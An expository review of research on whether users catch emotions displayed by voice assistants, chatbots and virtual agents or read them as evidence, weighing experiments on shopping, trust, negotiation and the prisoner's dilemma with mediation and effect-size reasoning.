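# Emotional contagion from robots, voice assistants and chatbots, and its effect on users' decisions

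## What emotional contagion is and how a machine's mood could reach a decision

Emotional contagion is the shift of a person's feelings towards an emotion that someone else displays. For example, one irritable colleague can make others in a meeting irritable. Psychologists have studied the process mostly between people, according to *Emotional Contagion*, a short review by Herrando and Constantinides (2021). Virtual characters, robots, voice assistants and chatbots now also display emotions, through faces, voices and the wording of their replies. Any of these is a *synthetic agent* when a user responds to it as a conversation partner or adviser. It is an open question whether users take on the emotions that synthetic agents display, and whether they then decide differently, for instance by taking more risk or trusting more readily.

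Suppose a woman asks a voice assistant whether she should put £2,000 of her savings into shares in a small mining company. The assistant answers in a bright, quick voice that the shares look like a good buy, and she buys them. The voice may have improved her mood and so made the risk of losing the money seem smaller. That would be an *affective process*, in which an expression changes the user's own feeling and the feeling changes the decision. Or her mood may not have changed, and she may have taken the bright tone as a sign that the assistant was confident about the company. That would be an *inferential process*, in which the user reads the expression as evidence about the agent's goals or the situation and decides on that evidence. Or the tone may have had no effect, and she would have bought the shares if a flat voice had said the same words.

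Her purchase looks the same in every case, but a designer who wanted to protect her would need to know which case applied. A pause before payment might let a passing mood fade, but it would do little about a false impression of confidence. If the words persuaded her, changing the voice would not help.

### Contagion and its neighbours

Marx, Sachs and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences*, describe contagion as a largely automatic and unconscious transmission of emotional experience that ends in a shared state. On the older account, a person sees a smile and copies it without noticing, and feedback from the person's own face then produces some of the feeling. Other psychologists, including Hess and Fischer, hold that people first appraise an emotional signal, and copy it partly to get on with whoever is making it. The definition can stay neutral between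 these accounts, and on whether a machine feels anything, since it requires only that the machine displays an emotion and that the user's feelings move towards it. If an assistant's constant cheerfulness irritates its user, that isn't contagion, because the user's feelings have moved away from the emotion displayed.

Empathy is broader and more loosely defined than contagion. It can include working out what another person feels, imagining oneself in that person's position, and feeling concern. Marx and colleagues describe contagion as a matter of feeling rather than reasoning. It need not be intentional or lead to comforting, and people need not distinguish their own emotion from the other person's. The questionnaire in *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), a study of chatbots that talked with users about wildlife, covers both. Participants rated how positive or negative they had felt during the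 conversation, how they imagined animals might feel, and whether they felt sorry for the animals. Only the first rating bears on contagion, and even that is ambiguous, because bad news about animals can sadden a person whatever the chatbot's tone.

Liking an agent is also different from catching its mood. A user may find a cheerful assistant charming and still feel as tired as before. Liking the assistant could make the user more willing to take its advice, so an experiment in which a cheerful agent is more persuasive is not enough to establish contagion.

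Chatbots also copy users' emotions, so a similar mood in a chat log doesn't show that the user caught it from the chatbot. Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions of Intimacy*, analysed more than 30,000 conversations with companion chatbots, mostly short excerpts that users had chosen to post on Reddit, and found that the chatbots closely mirrored the users' emotions. Influence can also run in both directions within one conversation. Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, had 334 people talk with a chatbot on set topics such as gratitude or depression. The chatbot's tone followed the participants' tone but was more positive in 90% of cases, and on negative topics the participants' messages became more positive as the conversation went on. This change is consistent with contagion, but it could also have happened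 because the opening prompt on depression asked about a time when the participant had felt very low, and almost anything written afterwards would be less bleak.

### Affect, mood and emotion

*Affect* is the general word for feelings. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016), in *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, define it as a felt quality of goodness or badness. They distinguish moods, which are mild, fairly stable and about nothing in particular, from emotions, which are stronger and about something, such as a passenger's anger at a late train. Someone in a bad mood may be unable to say why they feel that way.

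Researchers often place feelings on two scales. *Valence* is how pleasant the feeling is, and *arousal* is how activated the person is. Joy and contentment are both pleasant, but joy is higher in arousal. Anger and sadness are both unpleasant, and anger is higher in arousal. A voice might move a listener on only one scale. For example, fast, loud speech might raise arousal without making the listener's mood more pleasant.

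Feelings also differ in where they come from. Västfjäll and colleagues imagine someone eating ice cream in a sunny park when a charity worker holds out a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old facing starvation. Pity for Rokia is an *integral emotion* because the subject of the decision causes it. The good mood from the sunshine is *incidental* because its cause has nothing to do with Rokia, though people can mistake it for a reaction to her.

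In the share purchase, excitement at the thought of a profit is integral, while an improved mood from the assistant's cheerful voice is incidental, at least if the assistant sounds cheerful about everything. If it sounded cheerful only about good investments, its tone would be evidence about the shares, and the two kinds of feeling would be hard to tell apart.

### The two links

An affective process needs two things to be true: the expression changes the feeling, and the feeling changes the decision. Let X stand for the expression in an experiment (1 for a cheerful voice, 0 for a neutral one), M for the user's feeling and Y for the decision, such as the amount invested. A simple linear model then has two equations:

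M = i₁ + aX + e₁

Y = i₂ + bM + c′X + e₂

The i terms are starting levels, and the e terms hold everything the model leaves out. The coefficient a is the change in feeling that the expression produces. The coefficient b is the change in the decision for each unit of feeling, with the expression held constant. Whatever the expression does to the decision by other routes, inference and liking included, goes into c′. Putting the equation for M into the equation for Y gives the total effect of the expression:

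c = (a × b) + c′

If a is the effect of the voice on a user's feeling and b is the effect of that feeling on the decision, the product a × b is the voice's effect through feeling. This is called *mediation*, where one variable affects another through a third. Mediation is hard to establish because randomly assigning people to voices lets researchers estimate the causal effect a, but not b. If both voices say the same words, the wording can't explain a difference between the groups. This is harder to do in a text chat, where the wording itself carries the tone.

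If either link is zero, the product is zero. Even when both links are real, the product is usually smaller than either of them, because most psychological effects are well below 1 on the scale researchers commonly use. That scale is in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores spread. The *effect size* d, for instance, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. If a cheerful voice raises mood by 0.5 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of mood raises investment by 0.2 standard deviations, the voice raises investment through mood by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 standard deviations. That is £50 if the standard deviation of the amounts people invest is £500.

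Detecting effects this small requires many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, an experimenter needs about 64 people in each of two groups. A difference of 0.1 standard deviations requires about 1,570 people per group. An experiment with 100 people per group could therefore find clear contagion but no change in investment, even if mood does affect investing.

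The total effect can also be misleading about whether contagion occurred. If the cheerful voice adds £50 to the average investment through mood but takes £50 away by making people suspect a sales pitch, the two groups will invest the same amount even though contagion occurred. The voice could also change investment a great deal with c′ accounting for all of the change, in which case tone affected the decision without contagion. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter has to measure people's mood.

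### Measuring the feeling

The simplest way to measure a person's mood is to ask. Heffner and colleagues used a single question, "How happy are you right now?", with answers from 0 to 100. Asking is the most direct measure of what a person feels, but one rating after a conversation reduces the whole experience to a single number. Winkler and Appel (2024) point out in *Measuring dynamic emotional experiences in response to media stimuli*, a review of methods, that a feeling that rose and a feeling that fell can produce the same average. Asking halfway through interrupts the experience. Participants may also guess the purpose of a study with a conspicuously cheerful voice and report the cheerfulness they think the experimenter expects, which is called a *demand effect*.

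Researchers can check what people report against their facial expressions. Electrodes can record activity in the cheek muscle that pulls up the corners of the mouth and in the brow muscle that produces a frown. Software can instead read expressions from video, which is easier but less sensitive. It recognises joy best and does worse with anger, fear and sadness. Winkler and Appel add that the software may class people as angry when they are concentrating, a problem that matters a good deal for research on decisions.

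Small details of an experiment's set-up can change its result. In *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships*, Shepelenko, Kosonogov and Shestakova (2026) showed pictures of dogs to 88 people, 43 of whom wore facial electrodes, and let them donate money. The groups with and without electrodes donated similar amounts and reported similar emotions. But facial-analysis software's scores for sadness and anger correlated with donations only in the group without electrodes, probably because the electrodes covered some of the facial movements the software needed.

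People's facial expressions can also differ from their feelings for social reasons. Marx and colleagues paired 104 people, mostly students, for video calls in which they took turns describing something that had recently made them angry, happy or sad. Listeners reported more of the emotion that matched each story. For example, their average sadness on a six-point scale was 2.89 after a sad story and 1.17 after a happy one. But the software detected anger or sadness on listeners' faces in fewer than 3% of video frames. It detected joy in 56% of frames while they listened to an angry story, perhaps because they were smiling politely at a stranger.

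The opposite mismatch can also occur. In an earlier experiment by Mui and colleagues, described by Marx and colleagues, participants worked on a task with a person on a recorded video who either smiled or kept a neutral face. Participants smiled more at the smiling person, but their reports didn't convincingly show that they felt better. What a synthetic agent offers is more like a recorded smile than a stranger's true story, so a copied smile is poor evidence that a user has caught a machine's mood.

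Skin conductance follows arousal through sweat, which changes how well the skin carries a current and which people can hardly control. Winkler and Appel note that skin conductance cannot be used to distinguish one emotion from another, that it also responds to novelty, deep breathing and the anticipation of a task, and that about one person in ten shows no variation at all. A user thrilled by a risky share could give the same trace as a user who dreads it. Heart rate is ambiguous in the same way, and also because both the nerves that rouse the body and the nerves that calm it affect heart rate. Talking or moving changes it too.

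With chatbots, researchers can also score the sentiment of what users write. Heffner and colleagues had a separate language model rate each message from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). This method needs no equipment and follows the conversation turn by turn, but a user may answer a friendly chatbot in a friendly way out of habit, whatever their mood. The researchers also used sentiment to predict the average happiness of 193 people who had written journal entries instead of chatting. The predictions correlated with the happiness ratings at 0.47, which leaves more than three quarters of the variation between people unexplained.

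These measures often disagree. According to *A Multi-Component Model of Emotion Response Convergence*, the evidence that bodily, reported and behavioural signs of emotion move together is mixed. In the two-link model, random measurement error in M makes b look smaller than it is, so part of the effect that runs through feeling appears in c′, where it looks like an effect of inference or liking.

### Three games that measure decisions

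Researchers can measure the decision by recording purchases, gambles or donations. They also use short games for money, because the payoffs give trust, cooperation and fairness a monetary value.

In the *stag hunt*, two players separately choose a stag or a hare. The stag pays the most if both choose it, but a player who chooses it alone gets nothing. The hare pays a smaller amount for certain, so choosing the stag means trusting the other player to choose it too.

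In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything, so turning down a low offer costs the responder money.

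How useful a partner's smile is as evidence depends on the game. In the stag hunt, it can help a player predict what the partner will do, which determines the player's best choice. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a purely selfish player would defect however friendly the partner looked. In an ultimatum game, the responder already knows the offer, so the proposer's expression cannot change the payoff from accepting. A caught mood should therefore be easier to distinguish from a calculation about payoffs in the ultimatum game, although a responder may still read a smile that comes with a low offer as gloating.

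## The case that users catch a machine's mood and decide by it

The woman asking about mining shares may know that her voice assistant feels nothing. On the view that moods pass from machines to people, its bright voice can still lift her mood and sway her decision, because the effect doesn't depend on her believing anything about the assistant.

The idea comes partly from research on shops and banks. *Service with a Smile* (Pugh, 2001) found that bank customers were in a better mood after dealing with tellers who smiled and greeted them, though pleasant customers may also make tellers smile. The Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions applied the idea to machines in *Artificial Voices in Human Choices*, which asked whether an enthusiastic-sounding assistant could make shoppers excited about a product and encourage them to buy it on impulse.

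### How a person catches a feeling

In the eighteenth century, Adam Smith argued that we share other people's feelings by imagining ourselves in their place. Hatfield, Forbes and Rapson (2013) argue that contagion is usually more automatic. In the theory Hatfield developed with Cacioppo and Rapson, people unintentionally copy another person's smile, voice or posture, and feedback from their own bodies leads them to share the feeling. A voice assistant has no face to copy, but a user might start answering in its quick, bright manner and feel brighter as a result.

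Aucouturier and colleagues tested the feedback step with voices in a 2016 experiment, described in Lund University's *The way you sound affects your mood*. People read a short story aloud while hearing themselves through a headset, and software altered the sound to make them seem happier, sadder or more fearful. Their mood moved towards the emotion in the altered voice. They didn't notice the alteration, so they are unlikely to have been reporting what they thought the experimenters wanted to hear. But the software changed their voices for them, so the experiment can't show whether people pick up an assistant's tone by themselves.

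The evidence on faces is less consistent. In 2022 the Many Smiles Collaboration tested 3,878 people in 19 countries and found that they felt somewhat happier when they copied a smile from a photograph or followed instructions to move their face into one. The results were inconclusive when people held a pen in their teeth, a classic way to produce a smile without mentioning smiling. Hess and Blairy, in *Facial mimicry and emotional contagion to dynamic emotional facial expressions*, showed 41 women video clips of people expressing anger, sadness, disgust and happiness. The women copied some of the expressions and caught some of the feelings, but the analysis found no relation between the two.

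That is more of a problem for the three-step theory than for the view that users catch a machine's mood, since feelings may spread by other routes. In a text chat they would have to, because there is no face or voice to copy. Herrando and Constantinides conclude from research on reviews and social media that facial mimicry isn't crucial online.

Some people catch emotions more readily than others, and a questionnaire called the Emotional Contagion Scale measures this for joy, love, fear, anger and sadness. If contagion explains why a cheerful assistant sells more, the assistant should sell the most to people with high scores for catching joy. Researchers could easily test this prediction with machines.

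### Contagion between people

*Mood contagion* (Neumann and Strack, 2000) reports the human experiment that comes closest to listening to a voice assistant. Participants expected a comprehension test and listened to a recording of a dry philosophical text, read in a slightly happy or slightly sad voice. The words were the same and gave no reason to feel anything, but people who heard the happy voice reported a better mood than those who heard the sad one. Participants who were asked to repeat the text aloud also picked up the speaker's tone. Nobody had to make a decision, so the experiment covers only the first link, from expression to feeling.

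*The Impact of Voice*, a 2025 conference abstract, similarly reports that listeners felt better after happy voices than after angry ones. The study had no neutral voice for comparison, so the whole difference could come from the angry voices making listeners feel worse.

In *The Ripple Effect* (2002), Barsade studied mood contagion during a group decision. She put 94 business students into 29 small groups and asked each group to divide a pot of bonus money among imaginary employees. One member of each group was secretly an actor, who played one of four moods: cheerful, calm and warm, irritable, or sluggish. The other members' moods shifted towards the actor's, both in their own reports and in the ratings of people who watched videos of the sessions. Groups that caught a pleasant mood cooperated more and had less conflict. But the actor took part in the discussion throughout, and a pleasant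 colleague is easier to cooperate with even if nobody else's mood changes.

The largest study is also the closest to text chat. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014), Kramer, Guillory and Hancock altered what 689,003 Facebook users saw for a week. Facebook's software left out a share of friends' posts containing positive words for some users, and a share of those containing negative words for others. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote roughly one fewer positive word per thousand. The largest effect in the study was d = 0.02. An experimenter would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

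The Facebook researchers studied a huge number of people but found only a minute change in each, and they counted words without asking anyone how they felt. Herrando and Constantinides therefore overstate the result when they write that the researchers transformed people's emotions on a massive scale. But leaving out a few posts is a weak treatment, and an assistant that speaks to one person directly for several minutes might have a larger effect.

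### How a mood enters a judgement

Psychologists have proposed several ways a mood could affect an unrelated decision. Suppose an assistant has cheered a user up and then offers a gamble that wins £150 or loses £100, with the odds left vague. The gamble breaks even if the chance of winning is 40%, because 0.4 × £150 equals 0.6 × £100. In a neutral mood, the user would put the chance at 35%, expect to lose £12.50 on average, and refuse.

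Schwarz and Clore's theory of *mood as information* holds that people often judge something by asking themselves how they feel about it, and mistake a mood they already had for their reaction. In a 1983 study, they telephoned people on sunny and rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People were less satisfied on rainy days, unless the interviewer had first asked about the weather, which reminded them why they might be feeling low. By the same reasoning, the happy user should accept the gamble because they mistake their good mood for a good feeling about the bet. A reminder that the assistant sounds cheerful about everything should remove the effect. The weather result now looks doubtful, since Lucas and Lawless (2013) found almost no relation between weather and life satisfaction in data on more than a million Americans.

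In Forgas's *affect infusion model* (1995), the effect of mood depends on how the person is thinking. Someone who already has a rule against gambling applies it, and mood hardly matters. Someone who decides quickly may use mood as a shortcut, much as Schwarz and Clore propose. But mood can affect slow, open-ended thinking too, because a happy person more easily remembers happy things. Our user might think of past wins, raise the estimate from 35% to 45%, expect to gain £12.50 and accept.

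According to Lerner and Keltner's *appraisal-tendency* theory, an emotion's effect on judgment depends on more than whether it is pleasant. Fear makes events seem uncertain and out of one's control, while anger makes them seem more predictable and controllable. In *Fear, Anger, and Risk* (2001), they found that fearful people judged risks pessimistically and angry people optimistically. Happy people's estimates resembled those of angry people, so the happy user should again accept.

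According to the idea of *mood maintenance*, however, happy people avoid gambles that could spoil their good mood. Isen and Patrick (1983) gave some participants a small gift, then let all the participants bet chips that stood for their credit for taking part. Those who had received the gift bet more than the others when the risk was low and less when it was high. Suppose our user now puts the chance of winning at 45% but would count losing the good mood as a further £30 loss. The average result is then 0.45 × £150 − 0.55 × £130, or a loss of £4, so the user refuses the bet despite having become more optimistic about winning.

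The theories also differ on what would protect the user. Taking longer over the decision should help if mood serves as a mistaken shortcut, but it could strengthen the mood's effect if the mood works by bringing happy memories to mind. Their predictions also differ if the user catches anger from an assistant with an irritable voice. Lerner and Keltner's theory predicts more willingness to gamble, whereas a simple reading of mood as information predicts less, because anger is unpleasant.

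The view is hard to refute because its supporting theories can predict opposite effects. A researcher who finds that cheerful assistants increase gambling can cite mood as information, and one who finds the opposite can cite mood maintenance. Either result is much stronger evidence if the researcher has said beforehand which theory applies and at what stakes.

### An excited voice at the checkout

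The machine study that best fits this view is *The impact of emotional voice assistants on consumers' shopping attitude and behavior* (Kaiser and Schallner, 2022), which involved pens and erasers. Kaiser and Schallner trained speech software on recordings of a German voice actress so that it could speak any text in an excited, happy or uninvolved tone. Asked to choose among the three tones, 121 university students were right 90% of the time, and 224 online workers who knew no German were right 71%.

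Then 210 students each received ten euros to spend in an experimental online shop. Some shopped in silence, and the others heard either a recorded human voice or the synthetic one. They had to buy an eraser, a pen and a notepad, each available in cheaper and more expensive versions. At the checkout, the shop offered them an electrical item they hadn't asked for. They took home what they bought and kept the change, so spending more left them with less money.

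Kaiser and Schallner gave a fuller account in *Der Ton macht den Einkauf zum Erlebnis* (2020), published in the German market-research magazine *planung&analyse*. They asked shoppers before and after the visit how positive they felt, and recorded heart rate during it as a sign of arousal. The happy voice improved mood the most, followed by the excited voice and then the uninvolved one. Shoppers who heard the happy voice also trusted the shop most and were most satisfied with it. The excited voice raised the pulse most, both over the whole visit and when the special offer appeared. Shoppers who heard it bought the special offer more impulsively, chose more of the premium products and spent more in total.

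Kaiser and Schallner concluded that people catch emotions from computers as they do from other people. They describe a chain in which the voice (the stimulus) affects the shopper's valence and arousal (the state of the organism), which then affect the shopper's opinion of the shop and purchases (the response).

The recorded human voice sounded more natural and likeable than the synthetic one, yet the two had similar effects on shopping. This fits the view that users catch a machine's mood, which doesn't require the voice to be human or likeable. Shoppers who heard either voice also bought faster and more impulsively than those who shopped in silence. Park, Han and Sela (2026), in *Splurging with Alexa*, likewise found that people choose costlier upgrades more often through a voice assistant than on a screen. We can learn little about emotion from either comparison, because only the differences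 between tones bear on contagion.

Those differences don't fit the theories of mood very neatly. The happy voice produced the best mood, but the excited voice produced the most spending. If shoppers had simply mistaken a good mood for a good feeling about the goods, the happy voice should have sold the most. The mood-as-information theory does fit the satisfaction ratings, but it can explain the purchases only through arousal, which most of these theories cover in much less detail.

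Arousal is also the least well measured. If a user's pulse rises when a special offer appears, the rise may reflect interest in the offer, which is part of the decision, rather than a mood carried over from the voice. The excited tone might have made the offer sound like a bargain, and the prospect of a bargain might then have raised the pulse. Neither report describes a mediation test, and even a positive result could not show whether the arousal or the interest in the offer came first.

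planung&analyse also gives the order of the tones without effect sizes, for 206 usable participants. If the groups were equal and the human and synthetic voices are counted together, about 60 people heard each tone. That is enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, but could easily be too few for a smaller one. In 2022 Kaiser and Schallner wrote only that shoppers hearing the excited voice "seemed to buy more impulsively". But they also repeated the experiment online with a second, larger sample of 1,000 students, using the three synthetic tones. Again the happy voice improved opinions of the shop, and the excited voice made students more impulsive about the special offer.

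### Smiling agents and castle tours

Matsui and Yamada (2019), in *Designing Trustworthy Product Recommendation Virtual Agents Operating Positive Emotion*, studied trust, which usually comes before a purchase. They used Mei, an animated young woman who recommended package tours to two Japanese castles. Tsai and colleagues had already found that people catch emotions from virtual characters' faces. Building on that work, Matsui and Yamada reasoned that a smile and lively gestures would make viewers happier, and that happier viewers would trust Mei more. They expected detailed knowledge of a castle's history and the tour's price to raise trust separately.

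In each of four online experiments, people watched two films of Mei, one for each castle, and filled in questionnaires after each film. Positive affect is the total of eight answers on six-point scales. Trust is the score on a 20-question scale of closeness and trustworthiness, where choosing the midpoint on every question would give 80.

| People | First film | Second film | Positive affect | Perceived knowledge (1–7) | Trust |
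|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 178 | plain | smiling | 19.76 → 20.89 | 4.35 → 4.04 | 60.67 → 67.17 |
| 209 | plain | knowledgeable | 19.06 → 18.73 | 4.21 → 4.42 | 58.52 → 60.61 |
| 202 | smiling | smiling and knowledgeable | 18.82 → 18.84 | 4.12 → 4.25 | 58.13 → 62.90 |
| 246 | knowledgeable | smiling and knowledgeable | 18.01 → 19.22 | 4.26 → 4.01 | 55.29 → 62.84 |

Positive affect rose only in the two experiments where the smile first appeared in the second film, and trust rose most in those two. This is what contagion would produce. Just seeing a second film can't explain the better mood, because mood didn't improve in the other two experiments.

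The order of the films is still a problem. When Matsui and Yamada changed Mei's expression between films, they always added the smile and never removed it, so viewers could see what had changed and guess what the questions were about. Ratings after the first film provide a check, because each group had seen only one version of Mei by then. People who first saw her smiling reported a positive affect of 18.82, slightly below the groups that first saw the plain version (19.76 and 19.06). Their trust was no higher either. Matsui and Yamada didn't assign people to the four experiments at random, but they recruited them in the same way in the same month. If Mei's smile were contagious by itself, it should have raised positive affect after the first film.

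Even if the measured change in feeling is accurate, it looks too small to explain the change in trust. In the first experiment, positive affect rose by about 0.17 standard deviations and trust by about 0.35. If each standard deviation of positive affect had raised trust by a full standard deviation, which is a very generous assumption, the better mood would account for only about half of the increase. Trust also rose in the two experiments where mood stayed the same, so something other than mood can raise it.

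But viewers also thought Mei was less knowledgeable when she started smiling and gesturing. Matsui and Yamada suggest this may be because the movements looked awkward or even deceptive. Viewers were evidently drawing conclusions about Mei as well as reacting to her, though nobody in these experiments bought a tour.

### What the view has to show

Showing that users catch a machine's mood and decide by it requires evidence that their feelings changed, that their decisions changed, and that the first change caused the second, preferably all from the same people. Matsui and Yamada measured feelings and trust but no decision. Kaiser and Schallner provide better evidence because they measured feelings and purchases, and found that tone affected both. But an excited voice could raise users' pulse and make them more likely to buy the special offer without one effect causing the other.

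People about to buy something they want may already be excited, so finding that the shoppers with the fastest pulses bought the most wouldn't show that excitement made them buy. Schwarz and Clore's question about the weather suggests a stronger test. An experimenter could tell some shoppers, before the offer appears, that the voice tends to make people feel excited. If they still feel excited but stop buying on impulse, while other shoppers hearing the same voice go on buying, that would be good evidence that the feeling had led to the purchases. The warning must not change what shoppers believe about the offer, however, because an excited voice may also lead them to think the offer is a bargain.

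## The case that users read a machine's emotion as information

On this rival view, users treat a machine's expression of emotion as evidence. A shopper who hears excitement in an assistant's voice, for example, may conclude that the offer is a bargain without feeling excited. Users need to think that the machine's tone depends on something worth knowing, but they needn't think that it has feelings.

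### What each emotion tells an observer

Psychologists first developed this view to explain dealings between people. Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead (2010), in *An Interpersonal Approach to Emotion in Social Decision Making*, call their theory *emotions as social information*. People who bargain or work together rarely know each other's aims, but emotions help them infer those aims because each emotion has typical causes. How an observer uses this information depends on whether the two people's interests align.

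| Emotion displayed | Typical cause | Likely response if interests align | Likely response if interests conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Things are going well | Cooperate | Demand more |
| Anger | Someone else has blocked a goal | Cooperate less | Give way |
| Sadness or worry | A loss, or the threat of one | Help | Withdraw or press the advantage |
| Guilt or regret | Having wronged someone | Cooperate | Demand more |

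The theory also allows for contagion. Van Kleef and colleagues expect people to catch moods and act on them mainly when interests align, and to treat emotions as strategic information when interests conflict. In a study of professional cricketers, for example, players' moods followed their teammates' moods more closely than their opponents'. Van Kleef and colleagues also expect inference to matter more when people are motivated to think carefully about what an expression means.

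Anger in a negotiation is a useful test because catching it and reading it as information have opposite effects. Suppose a buyer gets angry about a seller's price. A seller who catches the anger will probably refuse to lower the price, while one who infers that the buyer is close to walking away will probably lower it.

### Working back from a smile

De Melo, Carnevale and colleagues (2014), in *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making*, proposed a way for observers to make these inferences. They started from appraisal theories, which hold that an emotion comes from judging an event against one's goals:

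event + goals → emotion

An observer who knows the event and sees the emotion can work backwards:

event + emotion → goals

They call this *reverse appraisal*. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose both players cooperate and the partner smiles. The smile suggests that the partner wanted both players to gain, since a partner who hoped to take advantage has just missed a chance. If the player cooperates but the partner defects, takes the larger payoff and smiles, the smile suggests that the partner enjoys profiting at the player's expense. If players simply catch the partner's mood, both smiles should affect their next choice in the same way. If they read the smiles as evidence, the first should encourage cooperation and the second should discourage it.

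Some invented numbers show how strong the reversal could be. The player starts out thinking that the partner is equally likely to be cooperative or exploitative. After joint gain, a cooperative partner would smile 80% of the time and an exploitative one 20%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a smiling partner is cooperative is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%.

After exploiting the player, a cooperative partner would smile 10% of the time and an exploitative one 70%. The probability then falls to

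(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 12.5%.

But the partner's move is also evidence. If the exploitation has already cut the player's estimate to 10%, the smile can only reduce it to about 2%, a drop that a questionnaire might not detect. *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions* formalizes a version of this reasoning, in which players combine a partner's choices and expressions to estimate how much the partner cares about other people's payoffs.

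### Identical strategies, different faces

De Melo and colleagues had 40 people, mostly students, play 25 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a virtual character. The character always defected first and then copied the player's previous move, a form of *tit-for-tat*. One version of the character smiled after joint cooperation and showed regret after exploiting the player, while the other swapped these expressions. Players cooperated in 44.6% of rounds with the first version and 23.8% with the second, an effect size of about d = 0.7.

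The result is weaker evidence for inference than it seems. Both versions followed the same strategy and used the same two expressions, but players didn't see the two expressions equally often. Against this strategy, a player who always cooperates loses out to Ethan in the first round and then has 24 rounds of joint cooperation. In those 24 rounds, the first version would smile and the second would look regretful. A player who caught Ethan's mood would therefore feel cheerful while cooperating with the first version and gloomy while cooperating with the second.

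A second experiment avoided this problem by showing each person a single reaction. The 926 online participants imagined that the first round had ended in a particular way and watched a video of Ethan's response. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely he was to cooperate next.

| Outcome of the round | Ethan's expression | Rating with a neutral face | Rating with the expression |
|---|---|---|---|
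| Both cooperated | Smile | 3.70 | 4.93 |
| Both cooperated | Regret | 3.98 | 2.90 |
| Ethan exploited the player | Smile | 2.91 | 2.67 |
| Ethan exploited the player | Regret | 3.21 | 4.63 |

Regret had opposite effects in the two situations, which contagion can't easily explain. The smile, by contrast, raised expectations after joint cooperation but made little difference after exploitation, perhaps because participants already thought badly of Ethan. But in another experiment, with 1,256 people, a smile after both players had defected lowered expectations.

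The facial expression was also unnecessary. When Ethan kept a neutral face after joint cooperation but the text "I like this outcome" appeared, the average rating was 4.68, close to the 4.93 for a smile. This gives some support for applying the theory to chatbots, although these participants were predicting Ethan's behaviour and had no money at stake.

To connect inference with actual choices, de Melo and colleagues had 145 students play 15 rounds and asked them, before each new move, how Ethan saw the last outcome. The belief that Ethan liked the outcome statistically accounted for the effect of his smile after joint cooperation. The researchers went too far in arguing that they could rule out contagion wherever such beliefs explained the whole effect, because they never measured the players' own feelings. A player whom the smile had cheered up might also have rated Ethan as more pleased.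 Being asked just before each choice may also have prompted players to reason about what Ethan thought.

The effect also looks smaller in later research. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for human participants from an earlier experiment that varied a partner's expressions, strategy and reputation. After allowing for the other factors, expressions explained 1.5% of the remaining variation, and the partner's strategy explained 18.3%. In the experiment with 40 people, expressions explained about 15% of the variation in cooperation. The designs differ, but small experiments often overstate effects.

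The same researchers also ran the game with language models, which saw uncaptioned pictures of the partner's face. Expressions had an effect of 0.012 on Claude 3.5, 0.030 on GPT-4o and 0.114 on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Newer reasoning models relied more on the partner's strategy and reputation, and expressions affected them only under some conditions. Language models have no face and cannot copy a smile, so these responses can arise without mimicry, though this doesn't show how people produce them.

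### Anger, and who seems to be behind the face

In research on people, Van Kleef and colleagues found that negotiators conceded more to angry opponents, which supports the view that negotiators read anger as information rather than catching it. De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch reported in 2011 that people also conceded more to angry virtual characters than to happy ones. But the characters had human names, and nobody had told the participants that they were dealing with a computer.

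De Melo, Gratch and Carnevale (2013), in *The Effect of Agency on the Impact of Emotion Expressions*, therefore told some people that a computer program controlled the character and others that another participant did. A program always controlled it. In the negotiation, 72 people acted as sellers negotiating the price, warranty and service contract for phones, and could earn up to 760 points. The buyer made everyone the same series of offers and looked either angry or neutral after the seller's first, third and fifth offers. Another 84 people played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a tit-for-tat character with either cooperative or competitive expressions, much like the two versions of Ethan.

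The last column of the table gives the effect size as r, a correlation that is 0 when expressions make no difference.

| Measure | Supposed opponent | Result by expression | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points conceded | Person | Angry 287, neutral 102 | 0.50 |
| Points conceded | Computer | Angry 167, neutral 157 | 0.03 |
| Rounds in which players cooperated | Person | Cooperative 73%, competitive 55% | 0.33 |
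| Rounds in which players cooperated | Computer | Cooperative 64%, competitive 54% | 0.18 |

People made large concessions to an angry counterpart when they thought it was a person, and almost none when they knew it was a computer. Perhaps they did not expect a program to lose patience and walk away. The finding that people concede to angry agents is therefore much less relevant to voice assistants and chatbots, which users usually know are machines.

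This belief mattered even though the faces were identical, which also counts against purely automatic contagion. But people may feel more when they think another person is involved. Van't Wout and colleagues found that unfair offers in the ultimatum game raised skin conductance when they came from people but not from computers. The belief could therefore strengthen either automatic contagion or the use of emotion as information.

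The evidence that believing one's partner is a person matters is much weaker in the prisoner's dilemma. Expressions had a statistically significant effect with a supposed person but not with a computer, but this doesn't show that the two effects differ. De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch tested the difference directly in the same data (*People's Biased Decisions to Trust and Cooperate with Agents that Express Emotions*) and found no clear evidence of one (p = 0.49).

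The negotiation result is stronger. Anger's effect was about 176 points larger when participants thought the character was a person, and the published averages and spreads imply a standard error of about 73. But they also imply that only about 12 people faced an angry character they thought was a person. *Agent or Avatar?*, by the same researchers, describes the same two experiments, so it isn't a replication.

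Concessions alone also don't show whether anger works. In *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), language models negotiated with each other, and angry buyers drew steep concessions but rarely reached a deal. Happy buyers reached more deals, with smaller concessions. An angry assistant might similarly win concessions from a user while making the user more likely to leave.

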